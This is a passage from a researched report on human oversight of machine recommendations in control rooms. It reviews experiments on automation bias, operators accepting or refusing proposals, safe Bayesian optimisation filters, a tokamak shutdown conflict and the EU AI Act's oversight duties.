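He was slightly slower with the advice and took slightly more actions, but neither difference was statistically significant. With one person and about 14 trials, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a longer account of the experiment, reports that he became faster as he got to know the grid and solved one scenario from memory. The researchers also measured his heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as mental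 effort rises. The measurements suggested more effort with ACAT in three of the six scenarios analysed and less in one, and were partial or mixed in the other two.

The engineer mostly ignored ACAT's advice and relied on the manual and his own experience. ACAT identified places by node number, while operators know them by substation name, so he would have had to translate each recommendation before using it. Its remedies also differed from normal practice, and he felt he had not used it long enough to judge its reliability. In one scenario he trusted ACAT at least as much as the manual, because he had a low opinion of the manual's procedure for that problem.

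Wenskovitch and colleagues do not report whether the recommendations would have worked better than the engineer's own solutions, so we can't tell whether he was right to refuse them. ACAT was also an early prototype that had learned only one fixed grid layout. The experiment is therefore more useful for identifying faults to fix than for measuring how much such advice helps.

### Automatic agents in simulated grids

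Automatic agents also choose switching actions, but without an operator. Many come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests started by RTE. In these contests, an agent controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps while demand changes and lines fail. Its score depends on how long it avoids a blackout and on costs such as redispatch and lost energy. One edition also had agents send alarms to an imaginary operator with a limited attention budget.

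*Power Grid Congestion Management* (2022) presents an agent that uses the method of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network suggests promising switching actions, and the agent looks ahead at their likely consequences before choosing one. Groeneveld and colleagues note that the approach reduced redispatch but needed a lot of training and computing power.

An agent with a high contest score can find a sequence of actions quickly enough to keep the simulated grid running. Agents can be ranked by score because they all face the same scenarios. Operators did not play those scenarios, so the scores do not show whether an agent would beat an operator. An agent can also score well on average despite an occasional blackout, which would matter far more on a real grid than a small saving on the other days.

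The simulated grid also omits part of the job. In a real control room, forecasts conflict with measurements, and switching may require a phone call to staff on site. *InnOpTEM*, a German research project that developed four ways of including topology changes in congestion planning, found that operators still had to check the results extensively for dangerous short-circuit currents, the effects of busbar faults, and power shifting into lower-voltage networks. The project concluded that its methods currently serve mainly as decision support. *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), PowerWeb's programme for a session with that year's contest winners, included a talk by a grid operator on the challenges of moving from the contest to the real grid.

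In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari (2025) used reinforcement learning on historical grid data from TenneT, rather than invented scenarios, and produced day-ahead plans in four to seven minutes. At that speed, GridOptions could draw up a new list whenever the forecast changed, although operators would still need time to study it.

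*Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* compares an optimiser with the measures that planners had scheduled. In its examples, the optimiser lowered the total it was minimising by up to 50.7%, and the planners' measures had already achieved about 70% of that reduction. If the total starts at 100, the planners bring it down to about 65 and the optimiser to about 49, which is about 24% lower than the planners' result. This difference may overstate the optimiser's advantage, because it was subject to only some of the constraints that planners have to respect.

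### Testing all three on the same days

None of these studies compares operator-selected, automatic and hybrid control on the same cases. The German comparison tested planners and an optimiser separately, but nobody chose among the optimiser's proposals. The GridOptions evaluation gave operators a list of proposed actions but did not compare this with another form of control, and the contests tested only agents.

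TenneT could make the comparison with recorded days. For each day, one operator would choose from the GridOptions list, a second would set some of the substations and leave the rest to the program, and a third would plan without the program. The program would also choose a plan on its own, using fixed weights. The operators would need the same time limit and should not have worked on the days they are given.

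The researchers should then score each plan against both the forecast and the flows that occurred. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues already suggest checking plans afterwards with real-time data. If the test used only the forecast, an operator who rightly doubted it would get no credit for choosing a more cautious plan.

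## Simulator experiments on operators, proposals and errors

In a simulator, researchers can give every operator the same emergency. They can also deliberately make the program recommend the wrong action, which TenneT could hardly do on a live grid. Most of these experiments use students, simplified tasks and sessions of a few hours, so they are better at showing how people go wrong with a machine's proposals than at predicting how often it would happen in a working control room.

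### Ten ways of sharing one task

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 university students play a simulation in which boxes of different sizes and colours moved towards a deadline at the centre of the screen. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for boxes that reached the deadline. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy for choosing which to tackle first. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* appears to describe the same experiment.

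The researchers divided the job into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by giving each part to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
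| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The last two levels differ only in monitoring, which the person and the computer share at level 9 and the computer does alone at level 10.

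Level 7 is the purest form of human-selected control, because the computer draws up the options and the student picks one. At level 5 the student also picks, but from options that both have supplied. Levels 7 and 9 differ only in who selects, and performance at the two levels did not differ significantly. Who selected also made no significant difference at levels 5, 6 and 8, where the person and the computer generated the options together. With 30 students and ten levels, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

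To test how well students understood what was going on, the researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked about its state. Students understood the priorities and progress of their tasks better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they did not have to select alone, than at level 7 or any other aided level. One might have expected the reverse, because choosing is supposed to keep people involved. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the extra work of selecting left students less time to look at the boxes. Workload was also lower when the computer did the selecting, according to the 1999 account.

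Other parts of the job had larger effects on performance. Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made all the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. They let the fewest boxes reach the deadline at levels 7 and 8. Picking from a computer's list was therefore among the best arrangements for keeping boxes from reaching the deadline, but not for dealing with the most boxes.

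Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. This is a reason for caution about designs like the Hypervision prototype, in which grid operators help write the plans. However, grid operators usually have minutes to do this, while the students had to keep up with moving boxes.

In some trials the automation failed three times, and each time the student had to work by hand for a minute. Students who had been working at level 3 or 8 recovered more slowly and then got less done. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to queuing boxes in advance, which kept students' attention on future tasks instead of the failure. Students who had been handling boxes one at a time recovered better.

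These failures were complete handovers to manual control. The computer did not offer a deliberately bad option among good ones, so the experiment did not test the situation where a human chooser should be most useful.

Keeping the final decision may at least help people stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with an arrangement in which the computer located and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster on a monitoring task. The box game did not measure this benefit, though faster monitoring does not necessarily mean better decisions about the target.

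### What an aid adds and what it costs

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a task much closer to process control. The simulator imitates the life-support system of a space capsule, which automatically regulates oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. The operator must identify which of nine faults has occurred, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. Meanwhile, the operator records carbon dioxide readings every minute and answers a signal that appears at random.

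Fifty-six engineering students were trained and divided into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For one of these groups the aid did nothing more, for another it listed the actions to take, and for the third it carried out those actions once the student approved. The last arrangement is the fifth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. No group chose between alternative actions, so the results apply more to approving a single proposal than to choosing among several.

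Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks, and the three aided groups had help in the middle three. During those middle blocks, aided students diagnosed nearly 100% of the faults correctly, except for one that the aid was set up to get wrong. Unaided students diagnosed about 91% correctly.

| What the aid did | Time to identify a fault | Oxygen outside its range |
|---|---|---|
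| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 s | 142.5 s |
| Diagnosed it and listed actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s |
| Diagnosed it and acted after approval | 20.9 s | 103.1 s |

Oxygen stayed in range better in the third group partly because the aid controlled the subsystem for them. Their faster identification of faults is harder to justify, because all three groups saw the same diagnosis at the same moment and the third group saved more than seven seconds only by accepting it sooner. Confirming the most complicated faults required changing something in the system and watching the result, and this group tended to skip that step.

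The loss of manual skill appeared in the last block. Students who had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen in range better than they had in the first block, as expected after hours of practice. Students whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than in the first block. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak, although the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The loss was confined to manual control. All the aided students got faster at diagnosing faults, including those who had received every diagnosis from the aid.

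Having the students carry out the recommended actions themselves therefore preserved their skill, at least over two days. However, they also let the oxygen drift out of range for about a third longer while the aid was working.

A pooled analysis of 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation shows a similar trade-off. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that performance always rises with more automation, and −1 that it always falls. The average correlation is +0.51 for routine work (16 experiments) and −0.34 for manual work after the automation breaks down (nine experiments). The correlation after a breakdown appears much more negative, at −0.90, in experiments that compare an aid that only analyses information with one that also selects actions. Human-selected control lies just beyond the boundary between these two kinds of aid, because the machine proposes the actions.

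But the figure of −0.90 comes from only two experiments, one of them the life-support study. Rank correlations also ignore the size of an effect, so the slight loss of skill among those students enters the average as −0.82. The pooled results support a general trade-off between routine gains and performance after a failure, but they do not show how much an operator loses by choosing among proposed actions instead of devising them.

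Regular periods of manual control are another possible remedy. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* tested 30 people at five levels of automation, with the automation running for anything from none of the time to all of it. The share of time under automation affected performance and awareness much less than the level did. It mainly changed workload and performance on a second task, watching a gauge. These results do not clearly support alternating control as a way to improve performance, but a short laboratory task is a poor test of skills that fade over months.

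### Following a wrong proposal

Automation bias can lead an operator to miss a problem that an automated aid has not pointed out, or to follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid, and the other half, who relied on their instruments alone, had a far higher response rate.

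Manzey and colleagues tested the other error near the end of the fourth block, when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the researchers had told them that the aid was not perfect and had explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly.

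The amount of help made no significant difference. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only gave a diagnosis, seven when it also listed actions, and five when it acted after approval. The amount of help did matter in other experiments that Manzey and colleagues review. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft made better decisions with an accurate aid than without one, and worse decisions with an inaccurate aid. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the kind of icing. The life-support experiment had 14 students in each group, so it could have missed such an effect.

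Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, apparently because they noticed that something did not fit. The others looked at the contradictory readings no longer than usual. Requiring operators to open each display before approving an action would therefore not have helped these 11.

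A second experiment, with 88 students, investigated this further and tested a remedy. All used the aid that acted after approval. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone received a wrong one. The table shows how many followed it.

| Correct diagnoses just before | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
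| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing a failure cut the error rate by more than three quarters. This is the best-supported remedy among these experiments, but the numbers are small. An exact test puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 4.9%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the groups that met the critical failure after only five correct diagnoses. When it came after 20 correct diagnoses, the difference was three errors against two, so the protection may fade.

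The students' checking suggests that the effect lasts longer. Those who had seen the aid fail later checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking as much, and the gap lasted the whole session. However, the session took about two hours, and a plant operator may go years between failures.

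Immediately after the critical failure, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Another four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they showed. Three of these four reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew about the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway. So most of these students erred through inattention rather than by knowingly trusting the aid over the readings.

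Making operators wait may also help. Manzey and colleagues describe another experiment, on essentially the same simulator, in which the most automated aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time, which operators could not shorten by approving early. These operators spent more time checking the diagnoses than people with a less automated aid, and were better at taking over after the automation failed completely. But practice and differences in time pressure could also explain this result.

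### Seeing the computer's route first

A proposal can also mislead people by stopping them from looking for alternatives. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot decided how to reroute four flights around bad weather, using maps, forecasts and a program that calculated the fuel and time for any route.

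Each pilot used one of three versions of the program, with ten pilots per version. In the sketching version, they drew every route themselves. In the version with suggestions on request, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had all these tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

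The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's main suggestion. For the second and fourth flights, the count includes any route on the same side of the storm as that suggestion.

| Flight | Quality of the suggestion | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Better than the alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
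| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Faster, but riskier | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the flight from Portland, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Most of those who sketched their own route stayed farther from it than the computer's route did. To draw the next leg, they had to zoom in on the map, which showed how close the direct path came to the forecast storm, and they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a suggested route looked at it on the national map and thought it was fine. Four of the ten pilots who sketched worked out routes on both sides of the storm, while none of the other 20 did.

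Looking at fewer alternatives did no harm on that flight, because the suggestion was reasonable. On the flight to San Antonio, the computer suggested passing between two large, severe thunderstorms in Texas. It treated the forecast as certain, but a pilot would know that such storms can grow and merge. Four pilots in the automatic group chose this route, as did one sketcher.

Layton and colleagues give this result great weight, but with ten pilots in each group, a gap of four against one could easily be due to chance. An exact test gives a probability of about 30% for a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ. The change in behaviour on the Portland flight is much better established, and it explains how pilots could accept a poor suggestion.

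The pilots who accepted the poor route had generally considered alternatives rather than simply obeying the computer. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route for that flight, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew the better, western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. That left the computer's route, which they had examined less critically. At least one later said he preferred the western route to the one he had picked, as did the sketcher who chose the eastern route. The sketcher had received no suggestion and had chosen one leg at a time, without ever comparing whole routes.

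Pilots who sketched their own routes without suggestions also made some poor choices. On the flight from Oakland, four of them went south of the storm, into a headwind. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind map. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot in the group flew around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required.

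Letting pilots decide when to see the computer's suggestion did not solve the problem on the Portland flight. Pilots who received suggestions only on request could have planned for themselves first, but nine of the ten took the computer's route, as many as in the automatic group, and none explored the other side of the storm in detail. The experiment did not test whether it would help to make pilots commit to their own plan before seeing the computer's route.

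Layton and colleagues propose having the computer show its best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots must look at the weather to choose between them. This resembles the varied lists of experiments that Savage and del Rio Chanona built for chemical engineers. Showing both routes might have exposed the weakness of the route through Texas. But Layton and colleagues did not test the idea, and they warn that people may focus on the displayed routes and miss a better one the computer left out.

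The last flight shows that some disagreements with a machine are not errors. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east. Pilots in all three groups split between the two routes, and nobody could say objectively who was right. A program that offered only the faster route would have hidden a choice on which experienced pilots disagree.

### Refusing a good proposal

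Air traffic controllers often have to turn or slow an aircraft to keep it away from another, and several solutions usually work. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) asked whether controllers would accept a machine's solution more readily if it matched their own style. They recorded how 16 professional controllers solved conflicts in a simulator, and later gave them the same conflicts with advice that the controllers believed came from automation.

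According to the magazine Leonardo Times, half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but successfully. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. Matching the controller's style therefore reduced refusals, but controllers still refused 61 of 256 of their own solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

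That number may reflect prejudice against machines, or it may mean that controllers do not always solve the same problem in the same way. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested both explanations and a third, that controllers had not understood the advice. Their participants were 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

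To measure consistency, the experiment had each controller solve the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Ten of the 14 were consistent all four times in at least one respect, such as which aircraft they moved or whether they turned it right. The other four were consistent three times out of four. A controller who solves a conflict one way 75% of the time and another way 25% of the time will disagree with a randomly chosen past solution 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. If four controllers in 14 are like this and the rest never vary, about 11% of replays will differ from what the controller would do today.

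By this rough estimate, inconsistency explains a little under half of the refusals. It could explain more, because a controller who always moved the same aircraft counted as consistent even if the direction changed. Only three of the 14 always turned the same aircraft to the right.

To look for prejudice, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. In questionnaires, the controllers favoured the human source. With only five participants, and part of one participant's data lost to equipment problems, the experiment was far too small to show whether labelling advice as human changes which advice people accept.

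The experiment with the nine trainees tested whether a more informative display would help. One version showed which directions were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed the safe combinations of direction and speed. Trainees thought the fuller display helped them understand why the program had suggested a solution, but its effect in the simulations was small. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), which also reports on nine trainees and two displays, found that they accepted advice more often when it matched their own style. The difference was about as large as in earlier experiments but, with so few people, was not statistically significant.

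Better explanations could also weaken the checks that catch bad advice. Westin and colleagues note that a well-designed explanation can raise trust and acceptance while hiding the automation's errors. The effect need not be harmful, since the battery researchers who worked with CoExBO chose more accurately when they saw explanations. A fair test would include some wrong proposals and measure whether an explanation helps people tell them from right ones, not just whether it raises acceptance.

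The refusals in these experiments probably did little damage. In the 2015 experiment, the researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to find alternatives they preferred. A controller who refused the advice and solved the conflict another way lost some time at most. The same rate of refusal would matter far more at a plant where the program's settings were better than the operator's.

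A program that matches the operator's style by proposing what they would have done anyway saves effort, but it adds no new solutions and repeats the operator's mistakes. Acceptance figures don't measure these drawbacks. Combining a person and a machine helps mainly when they disagree and one of them is right.

### How operators change with use

People may treat a program's later proposals differently from its first ones, as the life-support experiments showed. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes over repeated use.

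They separate four effects that a trial could measure:

- the immediate effect compares people using the aid for the first time with people who have never had it;
- the habituation effect compares people who have used the aid all along with people using it for the first time;
- the global effect compares people who have always had the aid with people who never have, and equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects;
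- the skilling effect compares people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it.

Suppose operators correctly handle 80 of 100 faults without an aid, 92 when they first use one and 88 after months of use. The immediate effect is +12, the habituation effect is −4 and the global effect is +8. If the aid then fails and they handle only 74 correctly, the skilling effect is −6. A one-afternoon trial would measure only the immediate effect.

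In many trials, participants see the advice on some randomly chosen decisions and not on others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a biased estimate of the aid's benefit, because the same person makes both kinds of decision. For instance, if using the aid has weakened someone's unaided judgement, their unaided decisions will be worse than those of a person who never had the aid, and the aid will seem more useful than it is.

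Their alternative is to randomly assign people to always have the aid, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. The life-support experiment came close to this design, since it had a group that never received help. But to measure lost skill, Manzey and colleagues mainly compared each aided group's last block with its own first block, which mixes any loss with the benefit of practice.

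A refinery could run the fuller version by switching off a program's recommendations for different shift teams in different months. If mistakes made without the recommendations would be too dangerous on the real plant, each team could do its unaided work on a training simulator, which would also give the operators practice in taking over.

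## Keeping unsafe proposals from being carried out

In the life-support simulator, 43% of the students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, so a plant can't rely only on the operator to stop a dangerous action. Engineers have three safeguards. A filter removes unsafe candidate actions before anyone sees them, a person can veto any that remain, and a protection system monitors the equipment while the action runs and intervenes if a measurement passes a limit.

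| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, before display | Actions that break a written limit or that a model predicts to be risky, however many there are | Hazards nobody has written down, and errors in the model or its sensors |
| Veto, before execution | Hazards an expert recognises from experience or from information the program lacks | Hazards the operator can't see or has no time to check |
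| Protection, during execution | Dangerous behaviour that shows up in its measurements, whatever the cause | Damage that happens faster than it can react, and anything it doesn't measure |

Filtering is simple when engineers can check a limit in advance, such as a rule that a valve must never open beyond 80%, but harder when trying an action is the only way to learn whether it is safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) gives the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must never exceed a critical value. The program has to predict the temperature for settings nobody has tried.

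### How safe Bayesian optimisation filters proposals

Safe Bayesian optimisation adds a model of safety to the usual search. The model predicts a safety measure for each setting **x**, such as how many degrees the reactor's peak temperature will stay below its limit. The program allows a trial only if

*μ*(**x**) − *βσ*(**x**) ≥ *h*

As before, *μ* and *σ* are the model's prediction and its standard deviation, and *h* is the lowest acceptable value. The left side is the lower confidence bound, and a larger *β* makes the filter more cautious. The program at the commercial cooling sites applied a similar test with *β* = 1.

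Suppose the reactor must stay at least 5 °C below its limit. Before any trials, the model predicts a margin of 0 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. One accurate trial at a feed rate of 50 kilograms an hour then gives a margin of 20 °C. The model uses the kernel exp(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²), where *d* is the difference between two feed rates and the length scale *ℓ* sets how quickly their results become less similar as *d* grows. With *ℓ* = 10 and *β* = 2, the filter treats three higher feed rates as follows.

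| Feed rate (kg/h) | Predicted margin (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) | Lower bound (°C) | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 56 | 16.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | Yes |
| 60 | 12.1 | 8.0 | −3.8 | No |

The filter rejects 60 although its predicted margin is more than twice the minimum, because the prediction is too uncertain. A good result at 56 would reduce that uncertainty, and the filter might then accept 60. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, expands the safe region in this way. It considers settings that might be the best and settings whose results might show that others are safe, and tries the most uncertain of them.

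The search has to start from settings that people already know to be safe. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on tuning telecommunications antennas, experts can take these starting settings from current practice. The program can then reach only settings connected to them by a chain of safe trials. If excellent settings can be reached only through unsafe ones, the filter will keep them off the operator's list.

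### When the model is wrong

Suppose the reactor is more sensitive than the model assumes, and the correct length scale is 4 instead of 10. At a feed rate of 54, the model should then predict a margin of 12.1 °C with a standard deviation of 8.0 °C. That gives a lower bound of −3.8 °C, so the filter should reject the setting. With the incorrect length scale of 10, the filter calculates a bound of 10.8 °C and allows the setting. Raising *β* to 3 would not correct the mistake, because the bound would still be positive, at 6.9 °C.

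*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cites a practical application in which wrong model settings led to safety violations. Many engineers choose fixed settings before the search begins, but they may have little basis for the choice when the function is unknown.

Choosing *β* is a separate problem. The proof that the true safety measure will probably stay above the lower bound for every setting throughout the search holds only if *β* is large enough. How large depends on the RKHS norm, which measures the size and roughness of the unknown function relative to the kernel. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that engineers have no reliable way to put an upper limit on this norm. Most applications set *β* to 2 or 3, which invalidates the guarantee.

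Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with *β* = 2. In 2,862 runs, or 29%, it tried at least one unsafe setting. They used only one function and set the safety threshold just below its average, so SafeOpt could be much safer on a plant with wider margins. In another test on 100 functions, the true function fell outside the model's confidence band at some point in 27% of cases on average, even though the model had the correct length scale.

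These rates can be this high because a search makes many predictions, even though the true value falls below the lower bound of a single bell-curve prediction only 2.3% of the time at *β* = 2. If a search ran 20 independent trials, each with a lower bound exactly at the threshold, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.977<sup>20</sup>, or about 37%.

Safe Bayesian optimisation can still prevent many violations. Stricker and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced violations by about 80% while tuning an isotope-separation process. That reduction would be valuable where a violation spoils a batch, but a plant where one violation could cause an explosion needs more protection.

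Fiedler and colleagues propose a filter that does not depend on the statistical model for safety. Engineers supply the largest possible measurement error *E* and the steepest possible change in the safety measure, *L*. After a trial with result *y*, the filter allows a new setting at distance *d* if

*y* − *E* − *Ld* ≥ *h*

If the reactor's measured margin is 20 °C, the error is at most 1 °C, and the margin falls by at most 3 °C per kilogram, the filter allows feed rates up to about 54.7. Engineers can estimate a maximum slope more easily than an RKHS norm, perhaps from physics or a detailed simulation. But if a reaction can suddenly run away, the true slope may be far steeper than their estimate, and this filter will fail too.

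*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes another method, which adjusts *β* as violations occur. The program keeps a running total of violations above an allowed rate and becomes more cautious as the total rises. At an allowed rate of 10%, one violation adds as much to the total as nine safe trials subtract. This suits processes that can tolerate occasional failures, since violations must occur before the program can learn from them.

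Wear can also make a filter's old data misleading. A cooling pump that kept the reactor safe last month may no longer do so. Programs can give old trials less weight or delete them, but either someone has to estimate how fast the equipment will change or the program has to detect the change itself.

### When a person's veto helps

An operator who knows a pump is failing can refuse a setting that appears safe from last month's data. A veto is also useful when nobody knows the limit well enough to write it down, as on C-2U, where the team feared damaging the machine. An expert may notice burn marks on an electrode or an unusual noise from a pump before either affects the score.

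Operators can also abort a trial that starts to look dangerous. The search program then has no final score for that setting, and without a record of the failure it may propose a similar one. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes remedies such as giving the aborted trial a fixed penalty, adding a pessimistic made-up result, or training a second model to predict which settings will fail.

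A veto adds much less protection when operators have too many proposals to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve a program's requests stop paying close attention to them. Its examples come mainly from software agents, but an operator who sees 288 cooling proposals a day could easily fall into the same habit. A filter applies the same check to every proposal, however many there are.

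A veto is also of little use when time is short, as with the five-second window in the blast-furnace example. Refusing can itself be dangerous. If the reactor is already overheating, rejecting a proposed cut in the feed leaves the dangerous setting in place, so the operator needs a safe alternative as well as a way to refuse.

A veto also fails when the operator and the program rely on the same faulty sensor. Suppose a filter misses 100 of 10,000 unsafe proposals, and operators accept 43% of the ones that reach them. If the operators' mistakes are independent of the filter's, 43 unsafe actions go ahead. Now suppose half of the filter's misses come from a false reading that also appears on the operator's screen, and nothing else reveals the error. The operator can't catch those 50 and accepts about 22 of the others, so about 72 go ahead. A second sensor or a look at the equipment would help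 more than a second person reading the same screen.

### A planned shutdown that ended in a disruption

Protection during execution can catch dangerous actions that both the filter and the operator have missed, but it can also interfere with safe ones. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes such interference in an experiment on the Swiss tokamak TCV.

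Wang and colleagues use a neural network to calculate the coil currents needed for a desired plasma shape. Conventional controllers then produce those currents and keep the plasma in position. The team chose this arrangement partly because it separates the network from the hardware and leaves room for a machine-protection layer between them. In the earlier TCV work by Degrave and colleagues, the network commanded the coils directly.

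The team also wanted to show that the system could end a shot early in a controlled way. A tokamak's central coil drives the plasma current by changing its magnetic flux, and the available flux is limited. The researchers chose low remaining flux as a simple trigger for the demonstration. When it fell below a threshold, an alarm would make the controller switch from the planned shot to a gradual shutdown, reducing the plasma's current and elongation together. The shutdown worked in simulation.

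In shot 87970 on the real machine, the alarm went off and the controlled shutdown began as planned. But a rapid fall in plasma current is also a sign of a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage a tokamak. The machine's disruption detector reacted to the falling current and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption.

Both layers responded to the signals their designers had chosen. They conflicted because the detector could not distinguish a planned shutdown from a disruption. A simulation can reveal this kind of conflict only if it includes both the protection system and the controller.

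It would be simplest to reduce the current slowly enough not to trigger the detector, if the plasma can last that long. Engineers could also send the detector the newly requested current, so that it reacts only when the measured current departs from the request. But then a faulty controller could request a dangerous drop and prevent the detector from reacting. It would be safer if the detector accepted a planned shutdown only when the current fell within the detector's own fixed limits on speed.

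Filters and vetoes can conflict in a similar way. An emergency action may be very unlike anything in the filter's data, so the filter removes it just when the operator needs it. Limits can also contradict one another, as some did at the commercial cooling sites. Engineers should therefore test shutdowns and other emergency actions with every safeguard switched on, and specify which one takes priority when safeguards conflict.

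*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reports too little integration between formal verification, which proves properties of a design in advance, and monitoring while the system runs. This was true of research on AI agents in four fields: power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputers, and communication networks. The paper also found human oversight inadequate in all four.

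### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
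- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

The article does not require a person to approve every action. A fully automatic controller could comply if a trained operator can monitor it and stop it safely. A system that asks for approval could still fall short if its operators cannot realistically judge the proposals. In the TCV shot, disabling the hardware ended the plasma violently, which shows why "a safe state" matters.

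These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

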